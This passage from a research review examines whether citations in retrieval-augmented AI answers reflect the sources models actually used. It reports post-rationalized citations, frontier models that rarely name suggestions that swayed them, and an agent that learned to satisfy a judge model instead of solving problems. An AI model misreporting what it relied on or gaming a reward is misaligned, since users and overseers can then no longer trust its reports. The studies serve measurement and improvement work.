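The control rate is 0 by construction for a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, since deleting the planted words restores the original context. The researchers had to measure it for passages borrowed from another question, which models cited in only 17 of 7,625 cases. The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. If the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the planted rate was between 79% and 90%, but the control rate was 100%. The high planted rate came entirely from how they had selected the passages, so they counted only citations attached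 to the claim they had copied the planted words from.

| Model and questions | Retrieved but uncited passage | Random passage | Passage cited for something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+, Natural Questions (no control) | 57% | 12% | 55% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen, QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Qwen, HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen, RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 10.6% |

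The first three question sets draw on Wikipedia, and the last, RAGTruth, draws on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the first column as about one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate is closer to one in eleven on QAMPARI and about one in eight (145 of 1,123) across the three sets. On RAGTruth it is one in 35. The researchers can't tell whether the web text or the longer answers explain the lower rate, and they warn against quoting a figure from one collection as a property of a model. The last column is based on only 61 to 123 claims for each Wikipedia set.

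### Why the two studies disagree

On Natural Questions, the two studies found similar results for random passages (12% and 10.8%), but their results for relevant, uncited passages differ by a factor of four. The control can't explain this gap, because it didn't change the repetition's result for those passages.

The two studies' rates differ partly because they counted different answers. Wallat and colleagues calculated their rates only from answers in which the original statement reappeared, between 63% and 70% of the total. Khan and Bhuyan scored every record, because the copied words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything. But even if Command R+ never cited the altered document in the answers Wallat and colleagues left out, its rate over all answers would still be between 36% and 40%.

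The repetition also used a stricter matching rule, checking only the citation on the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original claim. Without this rule, Qwen's rate on Natural Questions would have been 17.8%, so the rule doesn't explain much either.

The models differ greatly in size and training. The citation format is another likely cause. Command R+ could attach several citations to one statement, so it could add the altered document and keep the original. Qwen had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so it could cite the altered passage only in place of another. The first study therefore counted additions as well as replacements, and an extra citation is much less serious than a wrong one. Testing one model with both formats would show how much the format matters.

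### Does a moved citation mean the answer came from memory?

Both studies interpret a moved citation as post-rationalization, but other explanations also fit. In the Batman case, the model may have gotten Ledger's name from training, or it may have gotten it from the passage about him both times and then chosen its citation by matching words. In the latter case, the first citation was faithful and only the second was not. The test shows that the planted words can determine the citation, but not where the answer came from.

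The model may also have been following its instructions. Khan and Bhuyan told it to answer using only the numbered passages, and after the planting, the cartoon passage did contain the words of the claim. They acknowledge this reading but haven't checked by hand how often it applies. The cartoon passage already mentioned the Joker, so with "Heath Ledger plays the" added at the end, a generous reader could say that it supports the answer. Following instructions explains why the model might accept the cartoon passage as a source, but not why it cited that passage over one that states the fact properly. The researchers always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a bias toward text in that position could have contributed. Planting a paraphrase instead of the exact words would help show whether the model matches words or meaning.

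*Cited but Unused* tests for memory more directly, using the first of the two checks. It replaces a value with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles, and has the model answer again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages, and if it gives the original value, it relied on memory. For the parental leave question, a tester would change 20 to 26 in both the current handbook and the news article.

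This test can miss some uses of memory. A model may rely on memory when the passages agree with it and switch to the passages when they don't, and the test would count that model as using its context. The risk that a model answers from memory also depends on the subject. A model may know who played the Joker, but it can't have learned a company's new leave policy in training if the policy appears only in private documents. The employee's assistant is therefore less likely to answer from memory, though it could still cite the wrong passage.

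### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" together with either a relevant sentence, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or a similar sentence about something else. They then measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation bracket after the answer instead of ending the sentence.

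Their method, activation patching, copies some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measures how much of the difference in preference this restores:

score = (patched − irrelevant run) / (relevant run − irrelevant run)

Here each term is the model's preference for a citation, so a score of 1 means that the copied values restored the whole difference. Changing the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is the same in both runs. The model seems to mark the name as one that also occurs in the document. The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on the decision.

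The researchers infer that citing may run in parallel with answering and rely heavily on matching names. They could also adjust citing and answering separately. When they multiplied the output of the components involved in citing by 1.2, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, and the correctness of the answers hardly changed.

This makes the word-matching explanation of the planting results more plausible, but the experiment used one model and very short documents, and it did not trace how the model produces its answers. The irrelevant sentence was also about a different subject, so the model could pick the right sentence by matching names alone. Using an irrelevant sentence that mentions Uganda but not its capital would show whether the model checks anything beyond the name.

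### Training for correct answers

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train search agents, which are models that run their own searches before answering. During training, the model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the kind that earn a high reward. The reward is usually for a correct final answer. Khan and Bhuyan compared three such agents with the Qwen model they were all trained from, giving each model the same five passages. The table shows how often each model followed words planted in a retrieved but uncited passage.

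| Questions | Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents cited statistically significantly more faithfully than Qwen. The only significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search cited less faithfully than Qwen. This is unsurprising, since the agents weren't penalized in training for citing the wrong passage.

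The study could reliably detect changes of about seven percentage points. It would probably have detected a halving of the rate from training on Natural Questions or HAGRID, but not a small improvement. On RAGTruth, the rate was too low to fall by seven points. The agents also had to work in an unfamiliar way, without running their own searches. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for Qwen, so the two models' rates come from somewhat different questions.

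### Rewarding citations and reasoning

If a reward for correct answers doesn't improve citations, developers can reward the citations themselves. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models for long research tasks, has a judge model rate whether the cited snippets support each claim fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). *RSAT* (2026), which covers questions about tables, rewards a model when the cells it cites imply each step of its reasoning, and calls this "faithfulness". Both reward what this report calls support. A model that answered from memory and then found a supporting passage would earn the full citation reward, so such training could encourage post-rationalization. SelfCite avoids this by basing its reward on ablation.

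Other projects reward the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu et al., 2025) describes VERITAS, a training method that gives a search agent extra reward when its written thoughts properly use the text it has just retrieved. A judge model decides whether they do, and its decisions matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples. On average across seven sets of questions, 69.7% of thoughts passed for the agent trained with VERITAS, compared with 60.8% for Search-R1, and 44.7% of its answers were exactly correct, compared with 43.1%.

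The timing of the reward mattered. When the researchers applied it from the start, 76.6% of thoughts passed, but only 43.3% of answers were correct. They think the agent had learned to satisfy the judge instead of exploring other ways to solve the problem. The final version therefore rewards only correct answers at first and phases in the judge's reward later.

*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CRAFT, which requires the model to list the documents it will use before it reasons, much like the designs that select passages first. Training rewards the model for listing the right documents, answering correctly, and giving reasoning that a judge finds consistent and supported. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several documents, CRAFT raised the share of correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter model from 35.8% to 53.1%,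 and its score on the judge's overall test of faithfulness from 58.5% to 83.9%. The same training without the judge's reward reached 82.0% on that test, so that reward contributed little.

The researchers state that they use "faithfulness" to describe the written reasoning, not the computation behind it. The same limit applies to VERITAS, because a model can write a sound summary of a passage and still take its answer from memory.

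Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test as a training signal, penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. They haven't trained a model this way. The signal would take little compute and wouldn't need a judge, but a model could learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage without otherwise citing more faithfully. If the model was only following its instructions, the penalty would also punish it for doing so.

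Wallat and colleagues say a model that answers from memory should show this by citing itself or leaving out the citation. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) has models cite either the context or their own knowledge. These citations help the reader only if the model can correctly identify which source it used.

### Can frontier models report what they relied on?

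There seems to be no published planting test of a current frontier model. In the closest study, *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven frontier models on suggestions from users, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They told each model to end its answer with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none".

To test whether a suggestion influenced the model, the researchers asked the question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted the suggested answer but gave it at most once in those four tries. They counted it as non-influential if the model hadn't adopted the answer, or if it gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion.

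| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was non-influential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |

Nine of the eleven models named an influential suggestion at most 31% of the time. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, named suggestions more often but were also more likely to name ones that had made no difference.

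Models may treat retrieved passages quite differently from users' suggestions. The researchers tested passages only on small open models, using science questions with passages that argue for a wrong answer. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B named the passage in 98% of the cases where it influenced the answer and 65% of those where it did not, which suggests that it credited passages too readily. The same model almost never credited users' suggestions. The low figures for frontier models in the table therefore don't show that these models cite too few of the passages they use.

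Zhou and colleagues then trained the small models with a method called CREDIT, which takes a model's own answers, rewrites only the last line to match what happened when the researchers withheld the information, and trains the model on the result. Qwen3-8B still named influential passages in 86% to 92% of cases after this training, but non-influential ones in only 21% to 38%. A model trained instead to acknowledge a user's influence in its reasoning recognised influential suggestions fairly well there, but the line the user saw was no better than chance at identifying them. Rewarding better reasoning, as VERITAS and CRAFT do, may therefore leave the citations unchanged.

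CREDIT removes one piece of information at a time, so it has the same problem with repeated passages as leave-one-out scoring. In the "20 weeks" example, it would label both the handbook and the news article as non-influential and train the model to write that it had relied on nothing, even though the figure must have come from one of them.

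## What a reader can infer from a highlight, and from its absence

Suppose the company puts its current handbook on its public website, and a newer model learns the leave rule from it during training. The employee asks both the older model and the newer one her question. Each time, the handbook's sentence about 20 weeks is the only passage in the context, and the model answers "20 weeks" with probability 0.95. Without the passage, the probability of that answer would be 0.05 for the older model, which hasn't learned the rule, and 0.93 for the newer one.

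The passage's influence score, in log-odds, is about 5.9 for the older model and 0.36 for the newer one, although the passage supports the answer equally well in both cases. If the interface highlights only text that scores above 1, the employee sees the passage highlighted with the older model but not with the newer one.

Outdated knowledge has the opposite effect. A model that remembers the 2022 figure would hardly ever say "20 weeks" without help, so the current handbook gets an even higher score:

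| What the model remembers | Probability of "20 weeks" without the passage | With the passage | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the policy | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.89 |
| The current figure, 20 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| The old figure, 16 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 7.54 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite can give a low score to a source that supports the answer. This matters most when a developer uses the scores to discard text. In one experiment, they kept only the highest-scoring sentences and had Llama-3-8B answer again from those, which improved its answers on two sets of questions. If a model can answer correctly without the source, the same procedure could drop the sentence a reader needs to check the answer.

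SelfCite has a related weakness. Its reward for citing the handbook would be 2.94 with the older model and 0.02 with the newer one, so training would do very little to improve a model's citations for facts it can state without the source.

### Testing the scores on facts a model has learned

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) measured how much influence scores depend on the model's knowledge. To control that knowledge, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller compared three open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) with copies they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions, answered without any passages, from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

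For each of 1,987 questions, the researchers built a context from six passages, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents not used in fine-tuning. They then ran four methods on the original and fine-tuned models: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations of the answer with those of the context.

The methods ranked the passages quite differently before and after fine-tuning. The researchers measured agreement between the two rankings with rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and here gives half its weight to the top place. Scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so the least stable rankings were hardly better than chance. TracLLM was usually best at identifying passages that the original model needed for a correct answer, but its rankings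 were among the least stable.

Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell after fine-tuning, as expected from the parental leave example. TokenShapley's scores hardly changed, yet its rankings changed about as much as the others' (agreement of 0.42 to 0.46). This suggests that something besides the model's new knowledge was reordering the passages. Part of the reordering may be noise, since some of these methods use random samples, and Trinh and colleagues don't report how closely each method's results match when it is run twice on the same model.

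They argue that a faithful method should rank the passages the same way whether or not the model has learned the facts. That is fair if the reader treats a score as a measure of evidence. Under the causal definition, though, a passage matters less to a model that could have answered without it, so an engineer who wants to know what changed the output should prefer the lower score.

The researchers also tested whether the scores could separate passages the model had learned in fine-tuning from new ones, treating a low score as a sign that the model already knew the content. The best result was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. But they ran this test only on questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages. The model didn't need either kind of passage, so there was little reason to expect high scores for either. The result is good evidence that a builder can't use a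 low score to conclude that the model already knew a passage, but it doesn't show that the scores fail when an answer depends on a new passage.

Fine-tuning also only approximates ordinary training. In ordinary training, a model may see a fact hundreds of times in different words, whereas these models went through a small collection three times. According to the paper, the test questions and their answers came from the training set, so the models may have memorised answers without learning the facts in the passages. The original models could already answer about half the questions, so some of the "new" passages probably weren't new to them. Fine-tuning may also change how a model uses context in general. Comparison with a copy fine-tuned on unrelated text would have tested for this.

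Trinh and colleagues chose this approach because the makers of such models don't publish their training data. The researchers also recommend testing other fine-tuning settings. The fall in scores follows from how the methods work, so it should also occur with knowledge a model gains from ordinary training, though its size may be very different.

### Looking for the source inside the model

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) tried to detect the source of an answer from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text.

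The training examples came from Wikipedia passages. For a name in a passage, three prompts were used to check whether the model could produce it without the passage. If it could, the name was deleted from the passage before the model completed a sentence that called for it, so the name had to come from memory. If it couldn't, the name stayed in the passage, so the model had to get it from the context. A simple classifier then learned to tell the two cases apart from the model's hidden states.

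On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer, and the best version reached 0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the wording of the passage reached 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording revealed part of the difference but far from all of it. The simple classifier was also right at least 92% of the time on two other question sets without further training.

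When a paragraph contained the right answer in an unrelated sentence, the simpler classifier's score fell to 0.72 and the more complex one's fell to 0.54, which is close to guessing. This is a serious weakness for RAG, because a search for "parental leave" returns many passages in which the right number refers to something else.

When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. That may be an overestimate, given how the classifier reacts to stray copies of the answer. Still, the result suggests that the newer model in the parental leave example probably took "20" from the handbook, even though it would have written 20 anyway. This is compatible with the influence score of 0.36, because that score measures how much the model needed the passage, while the classifier is meant to detect whether the model used it.

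Models made more errors when they relied on the wrong source. When the answer was in the model's memory and the passage was irrelevant, errors were up to 70% more likely if the model relied on the passage. When the answer was in the passage, errors were about 30% more likely if the model relied on memory. Many answers were also wrong when the model relied on the right source.

The classifier can't choose which passage to highlight, because it gives one label to the whole answer and that label would be "context" for either handbook. It also needs access to the model's hidden states and has to be trained again for each model. Brink and colleagues tested it mainly on names. A developer could use it to add a warning that an answer may have come from the model's memory.

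### Truth, date and contradiction

A highlight can correctly mark a passage that supports the answer, yet the answer can still be false because the passage is outdated, as with the figure of 16 weeks. A highlight that marks text that influenced the answer, or text selected before the answer was written, is weaker evidence that the answer is true, because the model may have misread the passage or changed its meaning.

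None of the three kinds of highlight depends on whether a source is current. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page for pandas, a library for working with data, which correctly states that programmers can use the command *df.append()* in version 1. Version 2 removed the command. A highlight on that page fully supports "you can use df.append()", but a programmer who tries it in version 2 gets an error message. She needs to know which version the page describes, just as the employee needs to know the year of the handbook.

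The employee also can't infer from a highlight that the retrieved passages agree. Suppose the search returns both the current handbook and the 2022 one, and the assistant answers "20 weeks" and highlights the current one. To choose what to highlight, the system looks for passages that support the answer, so it skips the 2022 handbook, and she never learns that it gives a different figure.

Ablation could reveal the conflict. If the probability of "20 weeks" is 0.80 with both handbooks and 0.95 with the current one alone, the 2022 handbook has an influence score of −1.56. An interface could list passages with strongly negative scores as sources that disagree. In practice, software may discard these scores. Trinh and colleagues adapted four methods for separating sources, and all four adapted versions ignore negative scores. Ablation would also miss the conflict if the model discounted the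 2022 handbook as out of date, because the handbook's score would then be near 0. Using an entailment model to check the retrieved passages for contradictions seems more dependable.

### The words around a highlight

An employee with eight months of service sees "New parents may take 20 weeks of paid leave" highlighted and plans her leave. The next sentence of the handbook makes her ineligible, but any of the methods could leave it unmarked. A method that looks for support may mark only the first sentence, because that is enough to support "20 weeks". A method that measures influence would score the second sentence at about 0, because deleting it wouldn't make "20 weeks" any less likely. A system that selects text in advance may have missed the second sentence.

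*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied lost context in deep research systems, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. A judge model checked whether the full web page supported each snippet the systems had extracted from it. The judge found lost context in 3.8% of snippets from Nvidia's AI-Q and 6.4% of those from MS-Agent.

These rates are low, but the check wouldn't catch the employee's problem, because the handbook supports the sentence about 20 weeks and the snippet only lacks a condition. To find it, she has to read past the end of the highlight, which is easier if the link opens the document at that point instead of displaying the sentence alone.

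### What missing highlights mean

In most systems, text without a highlight may still have influenced the answer. According to OpenAI's guide to its web search tool, the citations in an answer show only the most relevant references. A separate "sources" field lists every URL the model consulted, which is often more than the answer cites. A developer has to request this field and decide whether to display it.

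Such lists may be incomplete too. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 answers from search assistants in March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models opened a median of ten relevant pages per answer and cited five. OpenAI's GPT-4o models seemed to cite every page they opened, but the researchers suspect that the logs listed only the pages the models cited. About 7% of those models' citations pointed to pages that weren't in the logs. Of all the answers, 15.6% had no recorded page visit, even though the assistants were in search mode.

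A model may open a page and use nothing from it, so the logs can't establish that the models exploited the pages they didn't cite. Strauss and colleagues nonetheless describe those pages as exploited.

Chance also affects which pages get a citation. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.4 answer everyday questions by searching the web. They picked 113 pairs of pages in which both pages came from the same search and supported the same fact. For a sample of these cases, they had the model write the final answer again with the search record and the rest of the input unchanged, and 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page changed.

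Layout also affected how often a page was cited. When the researchers rewrote a page with headings and lists, it got 0.5 more citations per answer than it did in continuous prose, while the competing page's count stayed about the same. One page about passport validity received no citations as prose and three or four with headings and lists. Across all pairs, the new layout raised the share of answers that cited the page at all by only 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance. For the employee, the missing highlight on the news article is very weak evidence that the model ignored it.

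An unmarked statement isn't necessarily invented. The newer model's "20 weeks" is correct and has a source in the context, but an influence threshold could leave it unmarked. Statements that follow from earlier sentences and quotations that the software failed to locate can also lack a highlight.

Hirsch and colleagues examined sentences in final reports that needed a citation but lacked an adequate one, to measure how often their content was invented. They called a sentence a hallucination if it wasn't fully supported by the material available to the model that wrote it. In AI-Q's reports, about 31% of these errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the system had a basis for the statement but had lost the citation or attached too few. Hallucinations made up about 11% of the errors for MS-Agent but 95% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model and often cited real pages for invented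 statistics. These percentages are approximate, because the researchers' automatic labels matched human ones on only 38 of 50 sentences. A missing highlight is thus a much worse sign in some systems than in others, and an ordinary reader can't tell which kind she is using.

The table assumes that every highlight is correct by its own standard.

| What the reader might infer | Highlight shows support | Highlight shows influence | Highlight shows text selected before writing |
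|---|---|---|---|
| The passage backs the statement | Yes | No, the model may have misread it | Only if the model kept the meaning |
| The model used the passage | No | Yes, though perhaps only for the wording | Probably, but it may have added knowledge of its own |
| The statement is true | Only if the source is right | No | Only if the source is right and the model kept the meaning |
| The source is reliable and current | No | No | No |
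| No retrieved passage contradicts the statement | No | No, though negative scores can reveal some conflicts | No |
| The surrounding text adds no conditions | No | No | No |
| Unmarked text had no effect | No | No, because known or repeated facts score low | No, because it may have affected the selection |
| An unmarked statement is invented | No | No | No, but the model added it without a selected source |

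### Sources that steer a search

An assistant that searches several times can rely on a passage without including anything from it in the answer. For the question about the Leeds office, the first search might return only the rule about personnel officers. The assistant then uses the rule to choose its second search, for the officer in Leeds, and gives Maria Okafor's name, citing only the staff list. The rule is not highlighted, even though the employee needs it to check the answer.

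In-weight knowledge can steer a search in the same way. *AgentIR* (2026) describes an agent trying to identify a musician from a set of clues. One clue mentioned a country that had been in the European Union since 1995. The agent guessed from memory that this was Sweden, Finland or Austria and used the guess to narrow its search. The guess was right, but a wrong one could have led the agent to pages that supported a wrong answer.

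Intermediate notes cause a further problem for influence scores. Once the assistant has written "leave is now 20 weeks" in its notes, the final answer may depend on the note and hardly at all on the handbook. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) passes influence along the chain:

influence of a source on the answer = its direct influence + the sum, over all earlier steps, of (the step's influence on the answer × the source's influence on the step)

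Suppose 80% of the influence on the answer comes from the note and 20% directly from the news article, while 90% of the influence on the note comes from the handbook and 10% from the article. The handbook's share is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the article's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. A method that counts only direct influence would credit the article but not the handbook.

However, written notes don't always show how a model used its sources. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) examined two-part questions, which need one document to identify something and another to answer a question about it. Some models gave the right final answer even though they couldn't answer the first part separately, and the first document still contributed to those answers. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found signs that models return to their original input in the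 middle and later stages of reasoning, so a method for tracing sources can't rely on the notes alone.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces sources through whole conversations. The software scores every earlier turn for its influence on a statement and keeps up to three. The trace ends at a user's message. If the model wrote the turn, the software repeats the scoring for that turn. If a tool, such as a database lookup, produced the turn, the trace continues from the point where the model called the tool.

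In one example, an airline's assistant told a customer that her travel insurance would provide a full refund. A single scoring pass over the whole conversation pointed to the cancellation confirmation, which didn't mention insurance. The step-by-step trace led back to the booking record, which listed the insurance, and to the message in which the customer gave a health reason.

On airline and retail conversations, two attention-based methods found 18% of the original sources on average when applied once and 87% when applied step by step. They identified the links between turns less accurately, with an F1 of 40 to 63% on the two models in the main comparison. Language models produced the reference paths, and people checked a sample. The scores therefore measure agreement with a plausible account of where the information came from, which may differ from what influenced the model. Tang and colleagues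 warn that a recovered path doesn't prove that the answer is true.

In deep research systems, separate models search, take notes and assemble the report, and a citation can get lost at each handover. For every faulty sentence, Hirsch and colleagues checked whether the model that wrote it had support and citations in its input. If it did, they moved back to the model that had supplied the input. They traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the model that assembles them. The note-taking model made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, compared with 30.9% for the assembling model, but many of its notes never reached the report.

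A one-line instruction not to use information without citations raised the share of properly cited sentences from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving the assembling model snippets from the pages instead of notes raised it to 69.7%. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the real gains may be smaller.

A system can also record its sources during the run instead of reconstructing them later. *ClueFlow* (2026), a method for training search agents, saves the pages an agent has just visited each time the agent writes down a piece of evidence, and links the pages, evidence and final answer. A judge model approves the evidence by comparing it with the known correct answer, which a deployed assistant doesn't have. *SearchAtlas* (2026) links each search query to the sentence of reasoning, search result or page that prompted it. When an agent opens a page and the software can't match its address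 to any earlier result, the software records the source as prior knowledge. That label is a reasonable guess, but the matching may have failed instead.

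## Do highlights help people who are checking to find errors?

Suppose someone in the personnel department has to check 100 of the assistant's answers before the company publishes them. For each answer, she has to find the relevant passage in the handbook, read it, and decide whether the answer agrees with it. If finding the passage takes a minute and judging it takes ten seconds, a link that opens the handbook with the right passage highlighted saves most of that time.

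People often skip checks that are too slow, difficult or expensive. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on summarising long documents and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the long summaries. Twenty papers described such evaluation as slow, difficult or expensive. People who use AI at work may have to check anyway, because policies in law, research and healthcare make the user responsible for the accuracy of generated answers (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

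But a highlight only helps the checker find the passage. She still has to compare it with the answer, and the highlighting may make it look as though someone has already done that. She also misses anything else she would have noticed while searching, such as the rule about twelve months of service.

In the experiments below, researchers told participants to judge an answer, a claim or a text, so the results show how well people check when asked to, not whether they would check unprompted.

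### Why average accuracy isn't enough

Researchers usually report the time per judgment and the share of all judgments that were correct. For someone looking for errors, the share of wrong answers that she rejects is more useful. An invented count shows how these figures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 90 of the 100 answers are right and 10 are wrong:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
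|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts | 81 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong answers she rejects | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct judgments | 89 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 6 |

With highlights, the checker's overall accuracy rises from 89% to 92%, but she misses three times as many errors. Someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would score 90%, which is higher than the checker's 89% without highlights.

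The average also depends on how many answers are wrong. If half of them were wrong and her habits stayed the same, she would score 85% without highlights and about 69% with them. Several of the experiments make 30% or 50% of the answers wrong so that participants encounter enough errors to measure. Errors may be much rarer in ordinary use, and people who rarely encounter them may check less carefully.

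### Faster, but no better at finding errors

Good highlights usually save time. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) tested this on crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online. The workers answered a yes-or-no question about each text they read. For abstracts of scientific papers, the question was either whether the study involved older adults or whether it involved technology for online social interaction. For Amazon reviews, it was whether the review was about a book. The workers had no AI answer to accept or reject, so the study has no separate figures for right and wrong AI answers.

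In the main experiment, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgments. The researchers rated highlights by how much they would help a worker reach the right decision, and varied the share of texts with useful ones from 0 to 100%. A control group saw no highlights. When every highlight was useful, the median time for the book question fell from 15.6 to 9.5 seconds. Useful highlights also saved time on the technology question but not on the question about older adults, perhaps because workers could scan for "older adults" or an age themselves.

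Accuracy did not improve significantly on any question. A second experiment gave 255 workers longer batches of abstracts, with useful highlights on 83% of them. Time per abstract fell by 34% in one version and 44% in the other, while median accuracy stayed at 67%. In the version with longer pages, 41% of the workers assigned to the highlighted task took it on, compared with 23% of those assigned to the task without highlights.

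Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found much the same with SymGen, which links each number in a generated text to its cell in a table. They recruited 60 people online and paid them extra for correct verdicts. Each person checked four summaries of basketball games, two with links and two without, against tables of statistics. When the checker moved the cursor over a linked number, a label showed the statistic's name and the matching cell lit up.

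Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error. The researchers created each error by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by no more than two, so a summary might give a player seven rebounds instead of six. People took 1.98 minutes per summary with links and 2.50 minutes without, and were equally likely to find the errors either way. They rated the linked version easier to check and felt slightly more confident in their verdicts when using it.

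These errors were unusually easy to expose. If a summary said that a player scored 38 points and the number's label read "three-point percentage", the checker could see at once that something was wrong. Even so, people didn't find more errors with the links. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, since people saw only about 60 faulty summaries in each version. It also provides no evidence about errors in the words between the numbers, which SymGen doesn't link.

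### When the highlight is bad

Ramírez and colleagues called a highlight "bad" if it could lead a worker to the wrong decision. The table gives the F1 scores for the technology question. The score without highlights was 0.72.

| Share of texts with useful highlights | F1 on texts with bad highlights | F1 on texts with good highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | – |
| 33% | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 66% | 0.55 | 0.73 |
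| 100% | – | 0.74 |

Good highlights raised the score by at most 0.03, while bad ones lowered it by 0.17 to 0.54. Some of this loss may come from the abstracts themselves, since one that is hard to highlight correctly may be hard to classify even without highlights.

Workers who saw no useful highlights were faster than those who saw them on a third of the texts. The researchers think the faster group learned to ignore the highlights and read elsewhere in the text. Occasional useful highlights may have kept the slower group looking at bad ones, which would also explain its very low score of 0.18. But this explanation doesn't fit the group that saw useful highlights on 66% of the texts, which had even more reason to trust the highlights and did better on the texts with bad ones.

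In a third experiment, Ramírez and colleagues used three programs to choose the highlights. Between 18% and 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the program and the question. On the technology question, workers shown highlights from any of the three programs did worse than workers shown none (F1 of 0.68 compared with 0.73). One program, built to answer questions, highlighted a passage even in abstracts that had nothing to do with the question. Current models should choose better passages than these 2019 programs, but people may be just as easily misled when a model chooses badly.

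### Highlights that made wrong answers more convincing

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes Highlighted Chain of Thought, a way of prompting a model to mark the facts it uses. The model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes out its reasoning and tags the places where it uses each fact. Software turns the tags into matching colours, so a reader can see which part of the question each step relies on.

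The highlights mark facts in the question, not in retrieved documents. But half of the questions in the study with people were about a passage included in the question, which is close to what a RAG system does. The other half were arithmetic problems.

The researchers had 63 students each judge ten answers, about half of which were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same answers without them. The students had two minutes per answer and couldn't use scratch paper or look anything up.

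| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students were 24% faster with highlights and accepted more of the right answers, but they did little better than chance on wrong answers.

The loss on wrong answers is better established than the gain on right ones. Results varied widely between students, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points. If the two groups were about the same size, the loss of 17.4 points is about 2.6 times its standard error, and the gain of 5.7 points is about 0.9 times its standard error. Part of both differences may also come from the scoring. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the verdict as "incorrect". The group without highlights was slower, and this rule raises a slower group's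 accuracy on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones.

The study also provides a real case of the problem with averages. Nguyen and colleagues estimate overall accuracy as

*P* = *M* × *R* + (1 − *M*) × *W*

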